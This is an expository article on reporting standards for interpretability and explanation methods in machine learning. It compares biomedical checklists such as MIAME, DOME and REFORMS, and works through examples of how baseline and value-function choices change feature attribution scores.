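# Reporting standards for interpretability and explanation methods in machine learning research

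## Explanation methods and what a reporting standard asks of them

An explanation method, in machine learning, is a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output or how it computes it. Researchers apply these methods mostly to neural networks, whose millions or billions of numerical parameters a person can't understand by reading them one by one. Authors often use the terms interpretability, explainability and explainable AI interchangeably for this work. A reporting standard for it is an agreed list of what a paper must disclose when it presents an explanation. Researchers proposed several standards in 2025 and 2026, but none is generally accepted yet.

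Explanations are useful partly because a model can score well for a bad reason. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues showed that a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks specific to each hospital rather than on signs of disease. Testing the network on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. A correct explanation might have, but readers can judge whether an explanation is correct only if the paper gives enough information.

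### The families of method

The most familiar explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a letter of DNA) a score for its share in one prediction. Gradient-based methods get the scores from the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. In Integrated Gradients the researcher picks a baseline, for instance an all-black image, moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and adds up the gradient on the way. The score of feature i is

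φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where f is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide the gap between the two predictions with nothing left over.

In perturbation-based methods, the researcher alters the input and observes the output, without using the gradient. Biologists often use the simplest version, in silico mutagenesis, changing one letter of a DNA sequence at a time and recording how much the prediction changes. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's predictions on them and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to a group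 of others. But most models cannot run with a pixel missing, so the researcher has to choose what replaces an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this is often the most consequential choice in the Shapley family of methods.

Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes at the layers between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, much of which is called mechanistic interpretability. A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a concept from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

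A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to address. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, and they name it after looking at the inputs that activate it.

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching. For example, a researcher runs a language model on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", replaces one component's activation with its value from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) define a component's score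 as the model's performance with the patch minus its performance without it. Repeating this over many components yields a candidate circuit. Lan and colleagues add that high scores do not establish that every component in the candidate is necessary. To check this, researchers must also drop each component in turn and see whether the circuit still behaves like the model.

### Why an explanation is harder to check than a prediction

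Researchers can test a diagnostic model's predictions by setting aside scans with known diagnoses, running the model on them and counting the mistakes. They usually can't test an explanation this way. They can inspect every number inside the network, but they have no list of which pixels "really" mattered to compare with a heatmap.

Researchers have tried to test explanation methods against known answers, for example by planting a rule in artificial data and checking whether the explanation recovers it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, report that no method consistently outperforms the others on such benchmarks, and they doubt that artificial data capture the complexity of real biology. They suggest using real data with a known mechanism instead, such as the short DNA patterns that transcription factors (proteins that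 switch genes on and off) bind to.

That is better, but it gives the correct answers about the biology, and the model may do something else. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) point out in *Position* that the proportion of G and C letters in a stretch of DNA can predict some regulatory outcomes very well, so a model can be accurate without having learned the binding pattern. An explanation of such a model that highlights the binding site would match the known biology but misdescribe the model.

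Most of the later argument depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects, whether or not the model works that way. A radiologist who finds that a heatmap "makes sense" is assessing plausibility. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of visual inspection in nearly half of the genomics papers they surveyed. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually uses. The two can conflict. A faithful heatmap of the pneumonia network would have highlighted the hospital's marks and looked absurd to a doctor, who would expect it to highlight the lungs. A heatmap that met that expectation would have hidden the defect.

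Faithfulness can at least be tested by experiment. In Zhou and colleagues' version of the deletion test, the researcher masks the positions of a DNA sequence in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks how the model's predicted probability falls. A steep early fall suggests that the model depends on the high-scoring positions. But a heavily masked sequence is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may come from the strangeness of the input. Masking the same number of positions at random gives a rough measure of that part, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting how much larger the drop is than under random masking, rather than the raw drop.

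Stability is how little an explanation changes when seeds, samples or minor settings change. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.) Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, with different seeds, and matches the resulting features by similarity. If most features have a close match, the result is stable across seeds. If a third have none, a claim about any single feature is less reliable than it seemed. Chen and colleagues use the term to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations, whereas Barez and colleagues include changes of seed, settings and wording. Stability alone proves little, since a method that highlighted the same central region of every scan would be perfectly stable.

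A null comparison repeats the same analysis where there is nothing to find. Zhou and colleagues suggest shuffling the letters of a DNA sequence and applying the same method to the result. If the shuffled sequence yields peaks as tall as the original ones, the original peaks are weak evidence. Replacing the scores with random numbers shows whether the ranking beats chance, and replacing the trained weights with random ones shows whether the explanation depends on anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents that methods from every family described above can return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

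### Disclosure, test and threshold

Proposals for better reporting contain three kinds of demand that are easily confused: disclosure, tests and thresholds. In the sparse autoencoder example, a journal could require disclosure by asking the team to state how many seeds it used, and "one" would be an acceptable answer. It could require a test by asking the team to train with five seeds and publish the agreement between them, whatever the result. Or it could set a threshold by requiring the agreement to exceed 0.7 before the team may claim to have found a feature.

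Sarpong and Commey mostly ask for disclosure. They want a paper to state the baseline and other mathematical choices used to compute its attributions. Zhou and colleagues also want tests. They would have every genomics paper apply at least three methods of different kinds, compare the scores with random ones, and report results over all the test samples instead of a few chosen examples. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for both disclosure and testing. They list what a paper should state about any causal claim and ask it to stress-test one assumption.

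Thresholds are rarer, with good reason, because whoever sets one has to defend the number. Barez and colleagues concede that cut-offs for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. Zhou and colleagues come close to a threshold when they tell researchers to stop if their methods strongly disagree or do no better than random, but they give no figure for "strongly".

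A paper can fully satisfy a disclosure standard by reporting every setting of a worthless explanation, so readers who treat compliance as a mark of quality will be misled. Lan and colleagues warn of this false sense of rigour. Thresholds create a different problem, because an author who must reach 0.7 has an incentive to keep trying seeds and metrics until a result does. Disclosure creates less of that temptation because no answer counts as a failure, which is probably the best argument for starting with it.

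### What one caption leaves out

In a hypothetical paper, a team trains a network to detect brain tumours on MRI scans, runs Integrated Gradients on it, and prints three scans with a red patch over each tumour. The caption is "The heatmap highlights the tumour."

The reader does not know the baseline. If it was an all-black image, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula above is zero for every black pixel, and those pixels get no credit whatever the network does with them. Bright pixels tend to get more credit. Many tumours are bright on certain kinds of scan, so the patch might turn red even if the network had learned nothing, and the reader cannot rule this out without a run on random weights. The reader also does not know where the team set the cut-off for red, and a lower one might have coloured half the skull.

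The team may have looked at only the three scans shown, or at three thousand. It may have tried another method or another seed and seen the patch move. The network may also have relied on a scanner label in the corner that the printed images crop out.

Even the verb "highlights" is unclear. It could mean that the red pixels overlap the tumour, that the network uses the tumour to reach its answer, or that a radiologist would work better with the picture than without it. Three pictures provide a little evidence about the overlap and almost none about the other two claims.

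A fuller caption, also with invented numbers, might read: "We computed Integrated Gradients scores for all 400 test scans, using a blurred copy of each scan as the baseline. A median of 40% of the top-scoring pixels fall inside the radiologist's outline, compared with 3% for random scores and 11% for a network with random weights. The scans shown are the best, the median and the worst." Readers can see immediately that this evidence supports only the claim about overlap.

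In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made an early call for this kind of match between claim and evidence. They complained that much evaluation rested on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives by who takes part and in what task. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation while doing the real job. For the tumour paper, that means radiologists making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding comparison with how much a human colleague's explanation would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task until lay people can do it. For example, a participant sees an input and an explanation and tries to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as how few features an explanation uses. It takes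 few resources and suits cases in which human studies have already validated the proxy.

Their rule is that the claim should match the type of evaluation. A team that says its heatmaps help doctors should report an experiment with doctors, or at least one on a closely related task. A sparsity score is not enough. They also asked authors to describe, in shared terms, the level at which they evaluated and the relevant features of the task and method, which is already a small reporting standard. Faithfulness plays little part in their scheme because they were mainly concerned with whether explanations serve people, but an explanation can satisfy its users and still be wrong about the model.

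The proposals of 2025 and 2026 give that problem more weight and start from different diagnoses. Sarpong and Commey hold that an attribution has meaning only relative to the settings that define it, so authors must state those settings. *The Dead Salmons* treats explanations as statistical estimates, which need error bars and null comparisons. Lin and Liu want papers that use causal language to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an observed effect to support a causal claim. Zhou and colleagues grade their requirements by effort, from a minimum for every paper up to laboratory experiments. The four proposals overlap considerably, and a researcher could follow all of them at once. The disagreements are over how misleading current reports are, how burdensome the required evidence would be to produce, and whether a checklist changes what researchers do or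 only what they write.

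## How computational biology, medicine and other sciences structure their standards

Biologists and medical researchers wrote reporting standards long before anyone proposed one for explanation methods. They had to decide who writes the list of items to report, what happens to an author who skips one, where the completed report goes and who reads it. The newer proposals mostly leave these questions open. The standards in this section give every paper the same list and do not award bronze, silver and gold badges as graded schemes do.

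### MIAME and the public repositories

A DNA microarray is a slide or chip that carries thousands of spots, each with a known DNA sequence. Researchers wash a fluorescently labelled sample over it and scan it, and the brightness of each spot shows how active the corresponding gene was. By 2001 laboratories were producing these data in bulk, but outsiders could rarely use them. Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001) complained in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* that authors left results on their own websites in assorted formats, often with no annotation. Most measurements gave only a change relative to some reference, and laboratories rarely used a standard one. Feature attributions have the same weakness, since an Integrated Gradients score means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

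MIAME came from the Microarray Gene Expression Data group (MGED), a grass-roots body without dedicated funding. Its members sorted the required information under six headings: the experiment as a whole, the array, the samples, the hybridisations (the step in which the sample binds to the spots), the measurements, and the normalisation that makes different arrays comparable. For hybridisations, for example, an author must report the solution, blocking agent, washing procedure, quantity of labelled sample, time, volume, temperature and instruments. Any choice is acceptable as long as it is reported. Brazma and colleagues deliberately avoided favouring any platform, software or method of analysis, because the technology was changing too fast for that to be sensible.

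Where biologists had no agreed term for something, an author could describe it with a qualifier, a value and a source, such as "cell type", "epithelial" and the edition of *Gray's Anatomy* that defines it. Researchers who study explanation methods could do the same for "stability", which groups define differently.

The one open disagreement was about the measurements. A microarray result passes through three stages: the scanned image, a table of readings for each spot, and a final table of activity levels for each gene. Brazma and colleagues asked for all three because the algorithms used along the way can affect the conclusions. But the images took up a lot of disk space, and a considerable minority of the working group did not consider them essential. The group kept the image requirement in 2001 but warned that it might revisit it. It seems to have lapsed since. The FGED Society (MGED's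 later name) lists six critical elements on its website. The first is raw data such as CEL or GPR files, which hold numbers extracted from the scans rather than the scans themselves.

The group made two smaller compromises that are also relevant to explanations. It encouraged authors to give an error estimate for each data point but did not require one. It also let manufacturers keep the exact DNA sequences on their arrays secret if they named the reference sequence each was derived from. A standard for explanations of commercial models will need a similar concession, because outsiders usually can't see the weights.

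At first, nobody enforced MIAME. Brazma and colleagues called it an "informal specification" for cooperative researchers, not a questionnaire, and said they had not tried to close every loophole. *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004) reports that biologists liked the idea, but almost everyone who responded asked for help carrying it out. In 2002 MGED therefore wrote a checklist and sent it to journals with an open letter. Defrancesco reported in *Journal trio embraces MIAME* that *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* had adopted the guidelines. The editor of *Cell* told her that journals had been "very much in the dark" about which data readers needed.

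Journals did not all adopt MIAME in the same way. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would make compliance mandatory, except for papers that use the microarray only to pick out a few genes for much deeper study. The journal's board was less strict about depositing the data in a central repository. The exception for gene selection is sensible and has a counterpart in interpretability, where a heatmap that only suggests an experiment needs less documentation than one that serves as the paper's main evidence.

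An author could still satisfy MIAME while keeping the files on a personal website. In 2004, Ball and colleagues, writing for MGED, asked all journals to require deposit in one of three public databases and to print the accession number, which lets readers find the record. They had not asked for this in 2001 because the databases were new and submitting data was a considerable burden. Better data-entry tools had since reduced that burden.

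Deposit also made database staff responsible for checking records. The Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), one of the three databases, belongs to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). In a 2012 copy of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NCBI tells authors not to quote an accession number until a curator has approved the record, and warns that it may remove records if problems with their format or content are not corrected. According to NCBI's *Guidelines for reviewers and journal editors*, authors can then create an access token that lets referees inspect the data before publication. The submission forms follow the checklist, so an author who completes every field complies almost automatically.

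By 2009, most scientific journals required compliance with MIAME, and other fields had copied its format for their own technologies (Brazma, *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, 2009). MGED had also proposed a related standard for sequencing, MINSEQE. The society has since closed, but GEO still asks for the same six elements, according to NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, last modified in July 2026. The standard outlasted the society largely because a permanent institution had built it into a form that people had to fill in anyway. Researchers have also studied whether authors comply.

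### DOME and its registry

MIAME standardised the reporting of measurements. *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2021) did the same for biology papers that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Over 50 experts from ELIXIR, a European organisation for biological data, developed the recommendations in a series of meetings. DOME stands for data, optimisation, model and evaluation. Its items are questions that authors answer in a supplementary table.

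DOME's data questions are mostly about overlap between training and test data. If nearly identical proteins appear in both, the model can score well by memorisation. DOME does not prescribe a way to separate the data, because the right method differs between areas of biology, but it has authors describe the one they used. Under optimisation, authors document the training settings. Under evaluation, they justify their metrics, give confidence intervals and show that a complex model outperforms a simpler one.

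Walsh and colleagues put interpretability under the model heading. They do not favor interpretable models over black boxes, since each has merits in some situations. They ask authors to say which kind they have built and, if it is interpretable, to give clear examples.

Walsh and colleagues ask too little of a paper about explanations. A team that trains a deep network and then runs SHAP on it can truthfully answer "black box", and the recommendations don't then require it to describe how it ran SHAP. A team that answers "interpretable" has to show examples but may choose them, and a few well-chosen examples make many explanations look better than they are. Walsh and colleagues also write that interpretable models can infer causal relationships from data, a strong claim for which they require no evidence beyond the examples. The recommendations also exclude unsupervised learning, so they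 don't cover sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels.

*DOME Registry* (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024) describes the database that now stores these reports. An author logs in with an ORCID identifier (a permanent number for a researcher) and submits an online questionnaire. The server checks that the identifier is valid, calculates a score and saves the entry as private. If a journal takes part, referees can read the entry through a direct link, and the journal's administrator can publish it after review. The entry then receives a unique identifier and the author loses control over it, though the journal's administrator can still revise it.

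The registry also contains reports that the papers' authors did not write. A search for open-access biology papers on machine learning returned over 4,000, and members of the ELIXIR group annotated a random subset. This gives the registry some content before journals require its use, which matters because voluntary registries can stay very small. AIMe, a comparable registry for biomedical AI, had 35 entries when Attafi and colleagues wrote.

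The DOME score is the number of valid answers divided by the number of questions. If there were 20 questions and a paper gave 15 valid answers, it would score 0.75. The software treats a field marked "No" like one left empty, so a team that admits it did not do something scores no better than a team that ignored the question. This weakens the main advantage of disclosure, which is that teams lose nothing by being honest. A badly built model can also score 1.0 if its authors describe it completely. Attafi and colleagues call the score preliminary and a rough approximation, and it is not suitable for ranking papers.

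### REFORMS and the choice of relevant items

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a checklist for any science that uses machine learning, not only biology. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Science Advances* published the final version in 2024. The checklist has 32 questions in eight modules: study goals, computational reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, data leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and generalisability. Data leakage means that a model has access during training or testing to information it would not have in real use. For example, a commercial sepsis predictor used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors typically prescribe them after diagnosing sepsis.

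The checklist reflects a consensus among its 19 authors. According to the *REFORMS* website, they came together after a workshop on the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science, which most of them had spoken at or helped organise. They started from the usual steps of a machine-learning project and from three older checklists: one for submissions to NeurIPS (a large machine-learning conference), one for prediction models in health research and one for AI in medical imaging. They then discussed the draft in an online meeting, edited it together, cut items that applied to only a few kinds of study, and separately flagged unclear wording. This is a reasonable way to draft a checklist, but the agreement is among people who already thought that reporting was a problem, and it doesn't show whether ordinary researchers in different laboratories would interpret the questions in the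 same way.

Each question has a written guideline. The one on sample size, for example, says authors should report the number of both rows and individuals, so a dataset with 10,000 rows from 5,000 patients needs both figures. In the form itself, Kapoor and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template*, authors enter the section or page where the paper reports each item, or justify leaving it blank.

Authors and referees decide together which items are relevant. Kapoor and colleagues chose this over strict adherence because some studies cannot satisfy every item. A team with confidential patient records, for example, may be unable to publish a script that reproduces every result. Authors could declare awkward items irrelevant, but they have to do so in writing, where a referee can object. The rule would suit research on explanation methods quite well. A team that can reach a model only through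 a company's interface cannot replace the model's weights with random ones, and stating this helps readers more than omitting the null comparison without explanation.

None of the 32 questions in REFORMS is about an explanation method. The closest is about why researchers chose their type of model. Kapoor and colleagues note there that a model for clinical decisions may need to be interpretable, but they take no side in the debate over whether and how to achieve this. The omission is partly due to the checklist's scope, which is research that uses a model's *performance* as evidence for a scientific claim. A genomics paper might instead claim that a DNA pattern matters because it received high attribution scores. The explanation is then the evidence, and the model's high accuracy, which REFORMS would cover, is only a precondition.

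### The medical model: numbered items with examples

Medicine has the largest collection of such standards. Kapoor and colleagues count over 500 checklists in the EQUATOR network, which gathers reporting guidelines for health research. The best known is CONSORT, for randomised trials, which dates from 1996 and has 30 items in its 2025 version. Authors list the page where they report each item, and many journals require the completed form. A companion document explains why each item, such as the sample size calculation, matters and quotes a published trial that reported it well.

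TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's outcome, follows the same pattern. Its 2024 revision, TRIPOD+AI, applies to both traditional regression and machine learning. Its 27 items cover topics such as how the team handled missing data, what it did about fairness and how others can obtain the full model.

The examples show teams how much detail an item requires. Suppose a standard for explanations had an item that read "State the baseline." A team could answer "zero" and believe that it had complied. But if the team has normalised its images so that the average pixel value is zero, then "zero" means a uniform grey, and a reader who assumes it means black will misread the heatmap. A printed example that gave the value, its meaning in the original image and the reason for the choice would prevent this misunderstanding better than a longer rule. Kapoor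 and colleagues came to a similar view when they drafted REFORMS. One of the main outcomes of their meeting was that each question needed its own guideline.

Medical reporting standards differ in whether they cover explanation methods. CONSORT is about how researchers ran a trial, so explanation methods are outside its scope. TRIPOD+AI has no item devoted to them. The 2020 version of CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, had an item asking authors to describe any explainability method and how they had validated it. REFORMS started from three checklists, including CLAIM, so its authors probably saw this item and dropped it as too specialised.

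MI-CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for clinical AI by Norgeot and colleagues, goes furthest of the medical standards. Unlike most standards, it gets authors to produce an explanation. One of its six parts is on examining the model, which suggests coefficients for tabular data and saliency maps (heatmaps of feature attributions) for images and text, with sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) for both. Authors should also discuss what the results imply about the model's performance. But MI-CLAIM has no items for the baseline, the seeds or a null comparison, and an author can comply with a heatmap that readers cannot check.

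### Three pitfalls in explaining biological models

Chen and colleagues address explanations directly in a 2024 *Nature Methods* article. It gives six researchers' recommendations, organised around three pitfalls, with published papers as examples of better practice. It has no checklist to fill in and no registry.

The first pitfall is relying on one explanation method. Different methods make different assumptions and often rank features differently for the same prediction. In studies of gene activity, they have ranked different genes as most important for classifying tissue types. Even a single method can give different scores when the baseline changes or when it is run again. Chen and colleagues recommend using several methods and varying their settings. They praise Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA, because its developers compared attention scores (the weights the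 network gives to different parts of its input), gradients and perturbations. If the methods conflict, researchers should test each against a known biological mechanism or, if none is known, in laboratory experiments.

A second problem is that researchers must choose how to turn scores for every letter of a genome into a biological finding, for example by searching the high-scoring stretches for recurring patterns. Chen and colleagues describe three DNA models whose developers had to summarise many separate sets of attention weights. Enformer's developers averaged them over the whole network, C.Origami's developers averaged them within each layer, and Nucleotide Transformer's developers examined them individually. A pattern that appears in only one set of weights could disappear in the first summary and stand out in the third. A paper that names its explanation method but not how the weights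 were summarised therefore omits a setting that can decide the result, and none of the general standards above has an item for this setting.

The third pitfall is cherry-picking, which means showing the regions where high scores coincide with known biology and leaving out the rest. Chen and colleagues think this usually happens without bad intent, because authors want to show their best examples. They recommend measuring agreement with prior knowledge over the entire dataset and reporting the features that do not fit. The developers of BPNet, which predicts where proteins bind to DNA, reported all 51 of the patterns they found and justified their choice of which to keep in the final set. Chen and colleagues disagree with DOME on this point, since under DOME a few clear examples would be enough.

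They also want a measure of stability for every method. In one of their examples, Washburn and colleagues averaged the gradient for each DNA letter over fifty models, trained in ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation. In another, C.Origami's developers varied the random seed and window size of one attribution method and found it less robust than two alternatives. Readers would not have learned this if the developers had reported only their preferred run.

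Chen and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with the mechanism inside the model, but much of their practical advice is to compare scores with established biology or expert annotation. One of their approved examples measures how closely the highlighted parts of a mammogram match the regions that experts marked. This is a good way to avoid cherry-picking, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chen and colleagues describe their advice as only the start of a standard, which seems right, because they identify what authors should examine but don't specify how many methods are enough, how to quantify agreement between them, or what a paper must include.

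### What the standards cover

The table compares the standards as designs. Its last column gives what each requires or recommends about explanation methods.

| Standard | Written by | Form of an item | What binds authors | Where the report goes and who checks it | Explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAME (2001) | MGED, a grass-roots society | A fact about the experiment, under six headings | Journal policy | Public repository; curators, then referees | Outside its subject |
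| DOME (2021) | Over 50 ELIXIR experts | A question | Journal policy, where it exists | Supplement or DOME Registry; referees and journal administrators | Say whether the model is interpretable; if so, give examples |
| REFORMS (2024) | 19 researchers from several fields | A question, answered with a page number or a reason for omission | Authors and referees choose the relevant items | Appendix to the paper; referees | No item |
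| CONSORT (1996, revised 2025) | Trial researchers and journal editors | A numbered item with a reason and a published example | Journal policy | Form sent with the paper; editors and referees | Outside its subject |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Researchers on clinical prediction | A numbered item | Journal policy | Form sent with the paper; editors and referees | No dedicated item |
| MI-CLAIM (2020) | Clinical AI researchers | A checklist entry, in six parts | Journal policy, where it exists | Form sent with the paper; referees | Examine the model, for example with saliency maps |
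| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Six researchers in machine learning and biology | A pitfall with a recommendation | Nothing | No form and no checker | Use several methods, the whole dataset and a stability measure |

Most of these standards cover the model and its data, and few cover the explanation. If the team with the tumour heatmap completed all the applicable forms, readers would learn how many patients supplied the scans, whether scans from one patient appeared in both training and test data, how the team chose its training settings and how uncertain the accuracy figure was. The heatmap would count towards MI-CLAIM's examination of the model. But the gaps in its caption, including the baseline and the run on random weights, would remain. Only Chen and colleagues' advice would encourage the team to use a second method and report results for all the scans, and no journal policy backs it.

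Much of the missing list could come from existing items, applied to the explanation instead of the model. REFORMS includes an item on which samples were excluded and why, and researchers could answer the same question about the inputs they chose to explain. Its questions about training settings and uncertainty would apply to the settings of an attribution method and the spread of its scores. MIAME's distinction between raw and processed data fits especially well. The raw data of an attribution study are the scores for every feature of every input, and the printed heatmap shows those scores after researchers have averaged, smoothed and thresholded them. If researchers deposited the raw scores, a reader could redraw the heatmap with a different threshold in a few minutes.

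Checks on submissions would be harder for interpretability researchers to copy. GEO has curators who examine submissions and an institution that pays them. The DOME Registry's automatic check covers only the author's identifier and how many fields are complete. Neither would catch a wrongly stated baseline. To catch one, a referee would need the model, the input, the code and enough time to rerun the explanation.

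## The view that authors must state the settings that define an explanation

A referee can check a baseline only if the author states it. Sarpong and Commey think reporting such settings is more than good record-keeping, because readers can't know what a paper's scores measure if it omits the mathematical choices behind them.

The case for this view is strong. The same model and input can give different scores under different settings, even when no one has made a mistake. No setting is neutral, because every method has to assume something about what it means for a feature to be absent or different. Readers usually can't work out the settings from the scores. Authors must have used some settings to get a result, and reporting them takes only a paragraph. If the authors relied on the software's defaults and don't know what they were, they should find out before they interpret the result.

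### One prediction, three baselines

Suppose a model multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the input is (2, 3), so the prediction is 6. (Sarpong and Commey use the same model at the input (1, 1).) To compute Shapley values with a single baseline, a researcher gives each absent feature its baseline value. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each score is the average of two changes in the prediction:

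φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ₂ = ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(1)]

Here v(∅) is the prediction with both features at their baseline values, v(1) is the prediction with only x₁ at its real value, and so on. For example, with baseline (1, 1), v(1) = f(2, 1) = 2.

| Baseline | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 3 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 3 |
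| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | ½(2 − 1) + ½(6 − 3) = 2 | ½(3 − 1) + ½(6 − 2) = 3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 6 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 0 |

With baseline (0, 0), a reader would conclude that the two features matter equally. With (1, 1), the second feature seems to matter more, and with (0, 3) it seems not to matter at all. All three calculations are correct. The baseline (0, 3) gives the second feature no credit because it already sets that feature to its real value.

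Readers can't work out the baseline from the totals. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, and both (3, 3) and (6, 0) add up to 6. Running a second method wouldn't help either, because Integrated Gradients gives exactly the same three pairs for this model. A team that ran both methods would see them agree perfectly but learn nothing about whether its baseline was sensible.

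### The five choices

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. Most methods involve only some of these choices. They use "reference" to mean the baseline, which can be one input or a distribution of inputs.

The value function v(S) gives the prediction when only the features in a set S are present. The table above uses the simplest version, with one fixed baseline. The two main alternatives take averages:

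Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_S̄)], with x′ drawn from the reference distribution

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], with X drawn from the data

In these formulas, x_S is the input's values for the features in S, and S̄ is the set of all other features. In the interventional version, the researcher fills in the features in S̄ from reference inputs, regardless of the values in x_S. In the conditional version, the researcher averages the prediction over cases that share the values in x_S.

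The two versions agree when the features are independent and the reference distribution is the data distribution, because knowing the present features then doesn't change what the absent ones are likely to be. Sarpong and Commey state that the features must be independent but leave the condition on the reference distribution implicit. Real features are usually correlated, so the two versions can differ greatly.

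For example, suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data and average zero. At the input (1, 1), the interventional v(2) is 0 because x₂ has no effect on the output, and the scores are (1, 0). The conditional v(2) is 1 because every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1. The scores are then (½, ½), so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

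Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional one for nearly all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. They object that the interventional one runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The interventional version seems the natural choice for finding out what a model uses, and the conditional one for finding out which features carry information about its prediction. Either is defensible, but "the Shapley value of income" is ambiguous unless the paper states which version it used.

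In Integrated Gradients and related methods, the total attribution depends only on the endpoints of the path, but the path taken between them affects how that total is divided among the inputs. In the multiplication example, a researcher could go from (0, 0) to (2, 3) by raising x₁ first and then x₂. All 6 points would go to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. Raising x₂ first would give all 6 to x₁, and a straight line would give 3 to each.

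Methods such as LIME need a perturbation distribution, which determines the altered copies of the input that the researcher tries. A feature can look irrelevant or decisive depending on how far these copies are from the original. The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which Sarpong and Commey use to show a weakness of plain gradients, also illustrates this problem. It reaches 0.993 at x = 1, where it is almost flat. A straight line fitted to copies very close to x = 1 has a slope of about 0.03, but a line through the points at 0 and 1 has a slope of 0.99.

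Some methods start from the output and divide it among the neurons one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. The equivalent setting for these methods is the conservation rule, which determines how each neuron's share is divided among its inputs. Suppose two inputs contribute +4 and −3 to a neuron whose share is 1. If the rule divides the share in proportion to the contributions, the inputs receive 4 and −3. If it doubles positive contributions first, they receive 1.6 and −0.6.

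The survey does not cover sparse autoencoders or circuits, but the argument extends to them fairly easily. In the activation patching example about the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower prompt is a baseline. A component's score could change if the replacement activation came from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate or from random words, so a paper on circuits should state which prompts it used.

### The ten items and the errors they prevent

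Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a ten-item checklist, R1 to R10, which they offer as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

R1 covers the model, the input and the exact output that the scores explain. If a paper doesn't state the output, readers may confuse a probability with a logit, the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability. A feature that raises the logit from 6 to 8 scores 2 on the logit scale but about 0.002 on the probability scale, where it looks irrelevant because the probability was already 0.998.

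R2 covers what counts as a feature and how the authors processed the scores for display. If they took absolute values and didn't say so, readers may assume that every red pixel raised the tumour score, when some lowered it. If a paper doesn't say what counts as a feature, readers may compare its scores for single pixels with another paper's scores for whole patches.

R3 is the reference. If a paper omits it, readers have to guess which row of the table above applies. Sarpong and Commey sensibly accept that scores change with the baseline. They object to hiding the baseline or presenting the scores as the only correct ones.

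R4 is the value function or perturbation distribution. If a paper doesn't state it, a reader can't tell whether a feature got a high score because the model uses it or because it is correlated with another feature that the model uses.

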